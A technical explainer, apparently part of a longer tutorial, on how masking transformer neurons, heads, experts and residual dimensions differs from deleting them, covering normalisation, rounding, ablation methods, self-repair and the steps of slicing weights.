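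The proof applies only to whole heads, because attention divides its scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$. Suppose someone removes two of a head's four query and key dimensions, and the remaining two give a dot product of 2 for one token and 0 for another. The masked head still divides by $\sqrt{4}$, which gives scores of 1 and 0 and attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the smaller head divides by $\sqrt{2}$, the scores are 1.41 and 0 and the weights are 0.80 and 0.20. The two heads are equal if the smaller one also divides by $\sqrt{4}$.

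Removing all the neurons in a layer is also different from removing the layer, because the output bias $b_{\text{out}}$ remains. CoFi, a method by Xia, Zhong and Chen, gives each layer its own mask, which multiplies the layer's entire output. CoFi prunes BERT, which applies LayerNorm after each addition to the residual stream. This LayerNorm still runs when the layer before it contributes nothing, so the smaller model has to keep it.

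When the masked model and the smaller model have equal outputs, their remaining weights also have equal gradients. Under ordinary gradient descent, the two models therefore stay equal during further training, as long as the masked weights stay at zero. Unless those weights are pinned, training can move them away from zero and bring the units back. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, treat removing neurons and pinning their weights at zero as interchangeable. They prune small networks trained on a synthetic task about odd and even numbers of bits, using either method, then retrain them for 1,000 steps.

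### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, therefore does not guarantee bitwise identical results for mathematically identical calculations, according to its documentation.

Adding a zero does not itself cause a rounding error, but it can change how the computer groups the other numbers. Suppose that four neurons contribute 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.3 to one entry of the stream, the second being masked, and that the computer adds neighbouring pairs first. In standard double precision, the masked model computes

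$$(0.1 + 0) + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6,$$

and the model with the second neuron deleted computes

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001 .$$

Deleting a unit also changes the shapes of the matrices being multiplied. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Inconsistency between `(A==B).all()` and `A.sum()==B.sum()`* explains that the software can pick a different multiplication algorithm for inputs of a different shape, so the outputs may not match bit for bit.

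Such errors are usually harmless, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens a model picks. When a model writes text one token at a time, a single different token can lead to a different continuation, so two equivalent models may write different texts.

### How to test whether two models are equivalent

PyTorch's developers check their own pruning tools by comparing a masked network with its pruned version. In Debian's copy of *test_structured_sparsifier.py*, the test masks a random third of the rows in selected layers and runs the network. It then cuts the rows out, runs the smaller network on the same input, and requires every output to satisfy

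$$|y_{\text{masked}} - y_{\text{deleted}}| \le 10^{-7} + 10^{-5}\,|y_{\text{deleted}}| .$$

For convolutional networks, which process images, both tolerances are $10^{-3}$. A code comment calls this "a little high" and says someone should check for a specific cause.

The developers run the test with and without pruning the biases. If a bias stays, the smaller network must add the masked row's leftover constant to the next layer, as described above. The test for ordinary layers uses 128 copies of the same vector of ones as input, so an error that affects only other inputs would go unnoticed.

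For a language model, a more thorough test would go as follows:

1. Switch off dropout and any other randomness, and load both models in 32-bit precision. Many models normally run in 16-bit formats, whose rounding errors can hide a real mismatch.
2. Run both models on the same fixed texts, some short and some long, and compare their scores for all possible next tokens. Do not compare texts that the models write themselves.
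3. Repeat the comparison in 64-bit precision. This keeps about 16 significant digits instead of about 7, so differences due to rounding shrink by many orders of magnitude, while a real mismatch stays about the same size.
4. If there is a mismatch, compare the residual streams after each layer. The first layer with a large difference contains the mistake.
5. Compare the smaller model with the original, unmasked one as well. This comparison should fail. If it passes, the removed units contribute too little on these texts for the test to detect a mistake.

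Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, tell developers adapting their pruning code to other models to make sure running with masks is equivalent to running the pruned model. The code includes a test script for this. It saves the full model with its masks, then removes the parts whose masks are near zero and multiplies the remaining masks into the weights.

Removing a part whose mask is near zero but not exactly zero changes the output slightly. During training, the masked model can differ more from the final smaller one, since the masks take time to settle. The code can therefore evaluate a model in training either with the current mask values or as a submodel that already has exactly the target shape. CoFi also learns masks between 0 and 1 and sets those below a threshold to zero at the end.

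### Dimensions of the residual stream

Some pruning methods also reduce $d$, the width of the residual stream, which shrinks every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. Each layer passes the stream on to the next, so a dimension has to be removed from every layer at once, and CoFi uses one set of masks for all layers. It removed only a few dimensions, for example reducing $d$ from 768 to 760. But when it could not remove any, the most heavily pruned models scored 0.5 to 1.8 points lower on three language tasks.

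Zeroing a dimension is different from deleting it, because the normalisation step divides by the number of dimensions. Take a stream of $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ whose last two entries are masked, and set all gains to 1. RMSNorm divides by

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 4^2 + 0^2 + 0^2}{4}} = 2.5,$$

so the first two entries become 1.2 and 1.6. After deletion the stream is $(3, 4)$, RMSNorm divides by $\sqrt{25/2} \approx 3.54$, and the results are 0.85 and 1.13.

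The ratio between the two results is always the same. If $d'$ of the $d$ dimensions remain, the masked model's values are larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d/d'}$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ in the example. Multiplying all the gains $g_i$ by this factor repairs the smaller model. Real implementations also add a small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root, as in the formulas that Raschka gives in *rmsnorm vs layernorm*. For an exact match, $\epsilon$ has to be multiplied by $d/d'$, because

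$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{d'}}\cdot\frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d'}\sum_j r_j^2 + \tfrac{d}{d'}\epsilon}} = \frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j r_j^2 + \epsilon}} .$$

**LayerNorm** also subtracts the mean, which the zeros change. The stream $(3, 5, 0, 0)$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.12, so its first two entries become 0.47 and 1.41. Without the zeros, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the entries become $-1$ and 1, which no single constant factor can turn into 0.47 and 1.41.

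More complicated corrections after the LayerNorm also fail. If the stream is $(3, 50, 0, 0)$ instead, the masked model gets $-0.48$ and 1.73. The smaller model gets $-1$ and 1 again, because with only two entries LayerNorm always returns $-1$ for the smaller and 1 for the larger. Its LayerNorm output is the same for both streams, so no later step can recover the difference between them.

The repair has to be made inside the LayerNorm. The smaller model can reproduce the masked one if it continues to divide by the old width:

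$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} r_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} r_j^2 - \mu^2 .$$

For $(3, 5)$ with $d = 4$, this gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 4.5, as in the masked model. Standard LayerNorm functions use the actual length of the vector, so this calculation requires custom code.

LayerNorm also fills the masked entries with new values. In the first example, each of the two zeros becomes $(0 - 2)/2.12 = -0.94$. Later heads and neurons would read this value if only the weights that write to the dimension were zeroed, so the weights that read from it have to be zero too. CoFi applies its masks to all weight matrices, including the query weights.

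Pruning code is usually meant to make the masked model behave like the smaller one that will replace it. One way to do this is to have the masked model's RMSNorm or LayerNorm average only over the dimensions that remain. The smaller model then needs no correction.

The mismatch matters more when more dimensions are removed. In CoFi's example, $\sqrt{768/760}$ is about 1.005, so the scale would be off by half a percent. Xia, Zhong and Chen also train the pruned model further until it converges, which gives it a chance to adapt.

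Xia, Gao and colleagues cut much more, pruning a Llama 2 model from a width of 4,096 to 2,048, which again gives a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If the masked model averaged over 4,096 dimensions and the smaller one over 2,048, without any correction, every head and neuron in the smaller model would receive input at 71% of the expected size. Attention scores would fall by half, because both the query and the key shrink. The smaller model would then fail the equivalence test in the repository. Ecosyste.ms' *princeton-nlp/LLM-Shearing issues and pull requests* lists a user's report titled "LlamaRMSNorm() layer differs from original llama". That title would fit a masked model that averages only over the remaining dimensions, though a title is weak evidence.

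### Queries and keys normalised across heads

Deleting neurons or heads leaves the width of the residual stream unchanged, so the normalisation before each layer doesn't invalidate the proof above. But some models also normalise the queries and keys inside the attention layer, before the dot product. The proof still holds if this step normalises each head separately, but not if it normalises the queries of all heads as one long vector, because each head's queries then depend on those of the other heads.

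Suppose that two heads have a width of 2, with queries of $(3, 4)$ and $(12, 0)$. RMSNorm over all four numbers divides by

$$\sqrt{\frac{9 + 16 + 144 + 0}{4}} = 6.5,$$

and the first head's query becomes $(0.46, 0.62)$. Masking the second head at its slice of the output projection does not change this, because the head still computes its queries. If someone deletes the second head, the average covers only $(3, 4)$, and the first head's query becomes $(0.85, 1.13)$.

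A constant factor cannot correct this, because the second head's queries vary with the text. To match the masked model, the smaller model would have to keep computing the deleted head's queries and keys just for the average, so deleting the head would save less computation.

Zeroing the second head's query and key weights as well gives a different masked model. The first head's query is then $(1.2, 1.6)$, and a larger gain can again make up for the difference from deletion. But this mask also changes the first head, which was meant to stay the same. In such a model, a researcher has to decide which masked version the smaller model should reproduce.

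A model's description may mention normalised queries and keys without making clear whether each head is normalised separately or all heads are normalised together. In OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.layer_norm*, from the library behind the OLMo family of open models, RMSNorm averages over the last dimension of whatever array it receives. With code like this, one has to check whether the program splits the queries into heads before or after normalising them.

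### Experts and routers

The proof also covers a single neuron inside an expert, because the router scores experts from the layer's input, not their outputs. Removing a whole expert falls outside the proof because the router selects a fixed number of experts, and deleting one can change which others it selects.

Suppose that a router gives experts A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0 for some token, and that the model uses the two highest. Let $E_A$, $E_B$ and $E_C$ be the experts' outputs. In many models, the weights of the chosen experts are rescaled to add up to 1. The weights of A and B are then

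$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^1}{e^2 + e^1} = 0.27 .$$

There are several ways to remove B:

| Change | Experts chosen | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | $0.73\,E_A + 0.27\,E_B$ |
| Zero all of B's weights and biases | A and B | $0.73\,E_A$ |
| Set B's router score to $-\infty$ | A and C | $0.88\,E_A + 0.12\,E_C$ |
| Delete B and its router row | A and C | $0.88\,E_A + 0.12\,E_C$ |

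If B's weights are zero, the router still selects B and assigns 27% of the routing weight to an expert that adds nothing. Deleting B's neurons but keeping its router row has the same effect. Deleting the row as well makes the router select expert C, which the original model did not use for this token, and increases A's routing weight.

Setting B's router score to $-\infty$ has exactly the same effect as deleting B. The router never selects B as long as enough other experts remain, and $e^{-\infty} = 0$ adds nothing to the denominator. Zeroing B's router row is not equivalent to deletion, because it gives B a score of 0. B would then tie with C in the example, and it would rank first for any token where A and C have negative scores.

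The standard form described earlier does not rescale the probabilities after the choice, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give A and B weights of 0.67 and 0.24. Deleting C affects the token even though the router did not choose it. The weights of A and B rise to 0.73 and 0.27, because C no longer takes a share of the probability. Zeroing C's parameters would not change the output for this token.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a router mask with deletion in two large models. Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into additional experts that a developer can remove before release. During training, they tested the model without these experts by setting the experts' router scores to $-\infty$, which avoided exporting and reloading the model for each test. For the final results, they physically removed the experts.

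The comparison used versions of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 from which REX was meant to remove knowledge about cyberattacks. Each model has 40 layers with 256 original experts and 8 added ones, and uses 8 experts per token. WMDP-Cyber is a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model and test | Router mask | Experts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, WMDP-Cyber | 27.8% | 27.9% |
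| Qwen3.5, MMLU | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Intern-S2, WMDP-Cyber | 26.0% | 26.5% |
| Intern-S2, MMLU | 84.0% | 84.1% |

All four pairs agree within one standard error. This is a lenient test, because the standard error measures how much a score would vary with a different sample of questions, and here both versions answered the same ones. Two models that compute the same function should give nearly identical answers. WMDP-Cyber has about 2,000 questions, so the largest gap is a net difference of eight or nine answers. Rounding could explain that, since a tiny error can change which expert ranks eighth or which of two close answers scores higher. Comparing the models' scores for each answer, first in 32-bit and then in 64-bit precision, would show whether rounding explains the whole gap.

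## What happens to the rest of the model when a unit goes silent?

Masking a neuron or attention head usually gives the same output as deleting it. Both damage the model partly by removing the information the unit provided. The rest of the damage occurs because later layers lose the unit's average output, normalisation rescales what remains in the residual stream, and other units change their outputs in response to changed inputs.

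### Zero, the average and other replacement values

A unit's activation may never be zero in normal use. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on half of all tokens and 6 on the other half. During training, the later layers adapted to a residual stream that always contains about five times the neuron's outgoing weights. Setting the activation to zero removes both the difference between 4 and 6, which carries the information, and the average of 5.

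Mean ablation keeps the constant by replacing the activation with its average over a sample of texts. Resampled ablation inserts the activation that the unit had on some other text. If the activation has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared change is

$$\text{zero: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resampled: } 2\sigma^2 .$$

For the example neuron, these are 26, 1 and 2. Resampling doubles the variance because the inserted value varies independently of the original one. Resampling still causes a much smaller change than zeroing here, but for a unit whose average is near zero, zeroing causes the smaller change.

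Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared the methods on individual dimensions of the heads' results $z_t^h$. Most, but not all, of these dimensions vary around zero. The paper also tested peak ablation, which replaces a dimension's value with its most common one. If a dimension has two common values, its mean can fall between them, at a value the dimension rarely takes. The table gives the percentage of correct top predictions (the next token for OPT and Mistral, a hidden token for RoBERTa, the image class for ViT) with a random half of the dimensions replaced.

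| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled (best variant) | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Pochinkov and colleagues explain the damage as lost information plus noise from activations outside their usual range. By that account, lost information causes most of the damage when the replacement is a constant. Mistral lost almost nine points even with the best constant, and only about three more with zero. Several of the gaps between peak, mean and zero were smaller than the variation between the three random selections of dimensions. Resampling did far more damage, partly because the inserted activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-written text or random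 pixels instead of ordinary inputs. With 90% of the dimensions replaced, zero was the best of the three constants for RoBERTa, but the model's accuracy was only 11%.

### Restoring the average with a bias

Mean ablation does not have to happen at run time. The average contribution of the removed units is a constant vector, so one can add it to the layer's output bias:

$$b_{\text{out}}' = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_{i\ \text{removed}} \bar a_i\, W_{\text{out}}[:,i], \qquad b_O' = b_O + \sum_{h\ \text{removed}} W_O^h\, \bar z^h .$$

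Here $\bar a_i$ is a neuron's average activation and $\bar z^h$ is a head's average result. The correction is exact for neurons without incoming weights, but it is an approximation for a working unit because it restores the average but none of the unit's information about the text.

Adding a bias vector takes few parameters. In Muse Glimmer, the vector has 6,656 numbers, a third of the number of weights in a single neuron, and one vector is enough for all the neurons removed from a layer. Models without biases need to have one added. A masked model and the smaller model made by deleting the same neurons stay equivalent if both receive the same bias.

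An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, built a pruning method, FLAP, around this correction. It estimates the averages from 1,024 text samples and looks for units that a constant can replace well. In the notation used here, neuron $i$ gets the score

$$S_i = \mathrm{Var}(a_i)\,\lVert W_{\text{out}}[:,i]\rVert^2 ,$$

which is the squared error that remains after mean replacement. A neuron with a large but steady activation gets a low score, so FLAP removes it early.

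The tests measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Neither method in the table retrains the model. Wanda-sp scores units by the size of their weights and inputs and does not correct the bias.

| Perplexity of LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text | Intact | 20% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
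|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAP | 12.62 | 14.62 | 17.62 | 31.80 |
| Wanda-sp | 12.62 | 22.12 | 38.88 | 366.43 |

The bias explains only part of this gap, because FLAP also removes more from some layers than from others. Perplexity at 50% pruning was 84.79 with Wanda-sp's score, equal cuts in all layers and the bias correction. An and colleagues also ran FLAP with and without the bias and found that the bias helped more as they removed more of the model.

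### Normalisation rescales the remaining outputs

Suppose one part of a model writes $(4, 0)$ to the residual stream and a unit writes $(0, 3)$. The stream is then $(4, 3)$, and RMSNorm divides it by $\sqrt{(16 + 9)/2} \approx 3.54$, so the first entry becomes 1.13. Without the unit, the stream is $(4, 0)$, the divisor is $\sqrt{16/2} \approx 2.83$, and the first entry becomes 1.41. The next layer therefore receives the other part's output 25% larger, although neither that part nor the width of the stream has changed.

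Removing a unit can also shrink what remains. If the other part writes $(4, 3)$ and the unit writes $(0, -3)$, the unit cancels the second entry. Removing it makes the stream longer, so the normalized first entry falls from 1.41 to 1.13. In general, if the other parts write $o$ and the unit writes $u$, removing the unit enlarges what remains after normalization whenever $2\,o \cdot u + \lVert u\rVert^2 > 0$, which includes every case where the two are at right angles.

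The last normalisation comes just before the model scores the possible next tokens. These scores, called logits, become probabilities through a softmax. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived what happens there when a head in the last layer is ablated and nothing but the normalisation follows it. Let $\ell$ be the correct token's logit, $D$ the change in the head's own contribution to it, and $S$ and $S'$ the divisors before and after. Then

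$$\Delta \ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,D .$$

Suppose the logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If the divisor stayed the same, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If $S/S' = 1.02$, it falls by only $0.51 - 0.2 = 0.31$. At a ratio of 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, even though the head had supported the correct token. The other tokens' logits grow by the same factor, so the model becomes more confident without gaining any information.

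Ablating a head usually shrinks the divisor on the tokens where that head contributes most. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in the small model Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resampled ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models and layers, the change in scale made up for around 30% of an ablated head's contribution on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as a rough indication, because the effect varies widely and they had to cap extreme values.

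### How other units respond

When a unit is silenced, later heads and neurons receive a changed residual stream, so their outputs change too. These changes often offset part of the silenced unit's lost effect, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the top token's logit with everything else held fixed. They then replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP with its output on other prompts and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers.

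Ablating a layer usually lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. A later attention layer often added more to that logit, as layer 20 did when attention layer 18 was ablated. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between a layer's direct effect and the response accounted for 92% of the variation.

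This model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout would have been a natural explanation, because it trains models to work with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda repeated the test with single heads and ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens it more than made up for the missing head. Part of the self-repair came from a few neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more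 than 16% of the tokens examined, so there was no fixed set of repair neurons.

**A constant response.** Does a backup unit switch on when something breaks, or does it respond to its input in the same way all along? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this in four models that judged statements to be true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The experiment varied the signal $\lambda$ in these neurons from 1, its normal strength, through 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to $-1$, where it favours the wrong answer. The contribution of a later unit $r$ followed a nearly straight line:

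$$E_r(\lambda) = c_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

If $c_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the unit contributes $-2$ in the intact model and works against the correct answer. When the signal is removed, the unit contributes 1, so it looks like a backup that the damage has activated, even though neither constant has changed. Of the 81 neurons and other directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The team had chosen directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at other strengths with a median error of 9% of the response's range.

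The replacement value also affects the amount of self-repair, because zero, mean and resampled ablation each leave a different signal behind. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. That is far below the 30% for whole heads, perhaps because changing one or two neurons barely alters the length of the residual stream vector.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer has just added, even when nothing has been removed. The reversal grows when the earlier layer's output is scaled up and shrinks when it is scaled down. If that output is removed entirely, the next layer can even add something in the same direction as the missing output. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, but single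 heads in GPT-2 do show self-repair, so reversal by the next layer cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

Self-repair can run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports an experiment that removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time, all of which retrieve information from the text. The backup response grows with each removal, while the heads that suppress copying of earlier tokens gradually stop doing so. After the tenth removal, almost no suppression is left, so reducing it further cannot offset any more losses.

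### Why single removals are a poor guide to joint ones

Michel and colleagues could remove most heads individually without much loss in performance, but far fewer together, partly because of self-repair. Suppose head A always adds 1 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron B adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9 - a)$, where $a$ is what A adds. In the intact model, B adds nothing, so removing it has no effect. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.1, because B then adds 0.9. Removing both lowers it by 1, ten times the sum of the separate drops.

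Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a backup like B can match a useless unit in the intact model in activation, gradient and the effect of removing it alone. A pruning method that ranks units by such measurements might therefore remove A and B together.

One example from a real model is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads normally supply "Mary". Ablating all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads make up for much of the loss. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

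*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by looking up what followed the current token last time. In its experiments, replacing the five strongest induction heads with their average outputs destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, doing the same to the whole community of 443 related heads destroyed 97.1%. Replacing 443 of the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%, so the number of heads alone does not explain the damage.

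Adding up separate effects can overestimate joint damage too. If an answer needs one head to find a name and another to copy it, removing either head loses the answer, and removing both does no further damage. In four of the models in the induction study, the damage from removing the top five heads plus the damage from removing the rest of their community is well over the damage from removing all of them together.

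**Thresholds.** Even without self-repair, small losses can go unnoticed until they add up. If the chosen answer leads by 1.5 and each of ten heads contributes 0.2 to that lead, no single removal changes the answer, but removing eight does. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures, focusing on heads that favour what the model learned in training over what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of these no single removal was enough. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3%, because one head produced 60.3% of the group's effect. Measuring the lead would reveal more than counting changed answers, because single removals still reduced it by 0.2 to 1.7.

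Ranking heads by individual importance can miss the group whose removal reduces accuracy most. In the video models tested in *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), ablating heads that attend to nearby parts of the picture reduced accuracy faster than ablating heads in descending order of individual importance.

Testing every combination of heads is impossible, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs alone. Gong and colleagues instead measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating a chosen set, and rank candidates by how much the effect increases. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Pruning methods can apply the same idea by remeasuring the remaining units after each round of removals.

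### Heads that attend mostly to the first token

An ordinary head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Sok and colleagues used this to choose which heads to remove. Their score is the average weight that head $h$ gives to the first token over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{score}_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{t1}^h .$$

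They first removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a high-scoring head rarely changed accuracy. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy, especially in Gemma, which has only 272 heads, while the other two models have more than a thousand each. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the deeper layers.

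Sok and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads together, leaving the first and last layers intact. They set the heads' output slices to zero, without bias correction, rescaling or retraining. Accuracy in the table is the average over eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Measure | Intact | 12.5% removed | 25% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Perplexity | 10.21 | 11.27 | 16.03 |
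| Gemma-3-4B | Accuracy | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 7.71 | 11.25 | 20.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-4B | Perplexity | 17.31 | 19.87 | 34.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.602 |

At 25%, Llama's perplexity rose 2.7-fold, while its average accuracy fell by only 0.042. The drop in accuracy is somewhat larger than it looks, because guessing would score about 0.34. Accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524 on MMLU but only from 0.822 to 0.810 on easy science questions.

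Removing heads can severely damage a model while barely changing its multiple-choice accuracy. With 12.5% of its heads removed, Qwen3-4B lost less than one point of average accuracy, but its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 0.861 to 0.317. On the programming test HumanEval, it fell from 0.750 to 0.543. These tasks require long answers, in which a single mistake can spoil the result.

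Looking only at perplexity could also lead a developer to choose the less accurate model. On Llama at 25%, Wanda-sp reached a perplexity of 10.75, about half that of the first-token method, but its average accuracy was 0.572, compared with 0.631 for the first-token method.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) report a similar conflict in *Magnitude Profile Pruning* after zeroing half the heads of RoBERTa-large. One way of choosing the heads gave a perplexity of 45.8 and another gave 42.2, but on a test of whether two sentences mean the same, the first method's score collapsed while the second's was still 81.4 out of 100. The evidence is weaker here because the perplexities come from the original model and the test scores from versions trained further on each task.

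One reason for such conflicts is that a multiple-choice test depends only on which answer scores highest, while perplexity depends on the exact probability of every token. If removing a unit multiplies all logits by the same positive factor, which can happen through the final normalisation, the ranking of the tokens stays the same but the perplexity changes.

Some of the rise in perplexity might also be easy to undo. A head that gives the first token all its attention always returns that token's value vector. The first token cannot attend to later ones, so if every text starts with the same marker, this vector never changes and a bias could replace the head exactly. Real high-scoring heads only approximate this behavior, and Sok and colleagues deliberately left out such corrections so that the results would reflect only the choice of heads. The score would be of little use for models like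 gpt-oss, whose built-in sinks give heads another place to put unneeded attention.

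## How are neurons and heads physically deleted?

Deleting neurons or heads means copying the rows and columns to be kept into smaller matrices, changing the sizes in the model's configuration file, and saving the result as a new model. The slicing takes only a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in loading the new model, because the programs that do this are usually written for models in which every layer has the same number of neurons and every key-value head serves the same number of query heads.

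### The procedure

Suppose someone wants to remove a quarter of the neurons in each layer of Muse Glimmer, and 4 of the 16 query heads in each group. The matrices of one layer, with the weights of all heads stacked, change as follows:

| Matrix | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{\text{gate}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ | 19,968 × 6,656 | 14,976 × 6,656 |
| $W_{\text{down}}$ | 6,656 × 19,968 | 6,656 × 14,976 |
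| $W_Q$ | 4,096 × 6,656 | 3,072 × 6,656 |
| $W_K$, $W_V$ | 256 × 6,656 | 256 × 6,656 |
| $W_O$ | 6,656 × 4,096 | 6,656 × 3,072 |

1. Choose the units with a mask and test the masked model. Then list the neurons and heads that stay in each layer. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the list of neurons.
2. Slice the MLP. Keep the rows in $\mathcal{K}$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and the columns in $\mathcal{K}$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, in the same order in all three. Siam and colleagues slice their models this way, with equal cuts in all layers.
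3. Slice the attention layer. Counting from zero, query head $h$ has rows $h\,d_h$ to $(h+1)\,d_h - 1$ of $W_Q$ and the columns with the same numbers in $W_O$. For head 5 of Muse Glimmer, these are 640 to 767. Cut rows of $W_K$ and $W_V$ only if no remaining query head uses them.
4. Slice everything else that has entries for individual units, such as the query and gate biases or the sink parameters of gpt-oss. The output biases $b_O$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ belong to the residual stream and keep their length. If the mask replaced units with their averages, add those constants to the output biases now.
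5. Enter the new numbers of neurons, query heads and key-value heads in the configuration file, and state the head width explicitly.
6. Save the model and load it in a new process. Make the loader stop if a weight is missing or has the wrong shape, since some loaders fill such gaps with random numbers.
7. Compare the outputs with those of the masked model, using the equivalence test described earlier.

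The head width in step 5 matters because some programs calculate it as $d/H$. They rely on $d = H d_h$, which is true of many models before deletion and which *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* assumes. For a model with a stream width of 4,096 and 32 heads, the formula gives the correct head width of 128. After deleting 8 heads, it gives $4{,}096/24 \approx 170.67$, and the model no longer loads.

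Some software arranges the weights differently from the formulas. When vLLM, a program for running language models, loads a model, it combines the query, key and value matrices into one, and does the same with the gate and up matrices. In a combined gate and up matrix for Muse Glimmer, neuron $i$ would have rows $i$ and $i + 19{,}968$. Transformers, a widely used library of open models, stores the weights of GPT-2's layers transposed, according to Hugging Face's *Custom Layers and Utilities*, so one has to swap rows and columns in the steps above.

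Deleting a head also shifts the numbers of the heads after it. After head 1 is deleted, for example, the original head 5 is at position 4. Older versions of Transformers had a helper function that kept track of this. In reply to oanoufa's *ImportError for function find_pruneable_heads_and_indices*, someone explained that version 5 no longer contains the function and supplied replacement code.

### Query heads and their groups

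In grouped-query attention, deleting a key-value head requires deleting all the query heads in its group. In Muse Glimmer, where each layer has two key-value heads, deleting one therefore removes half of the layer's query heads. $W_Q$ shrinks to 2,048 rows, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to 128 rows each, and $W_O$ to 2,048 columns.

Individual query heads can go while their key-value head stays, but standard code does not store which query head belongs to which group. It calculates the group from the head's number:

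$$g(h) = \left\lfloor \frac{h}{H/G} \right\rfloor .$$

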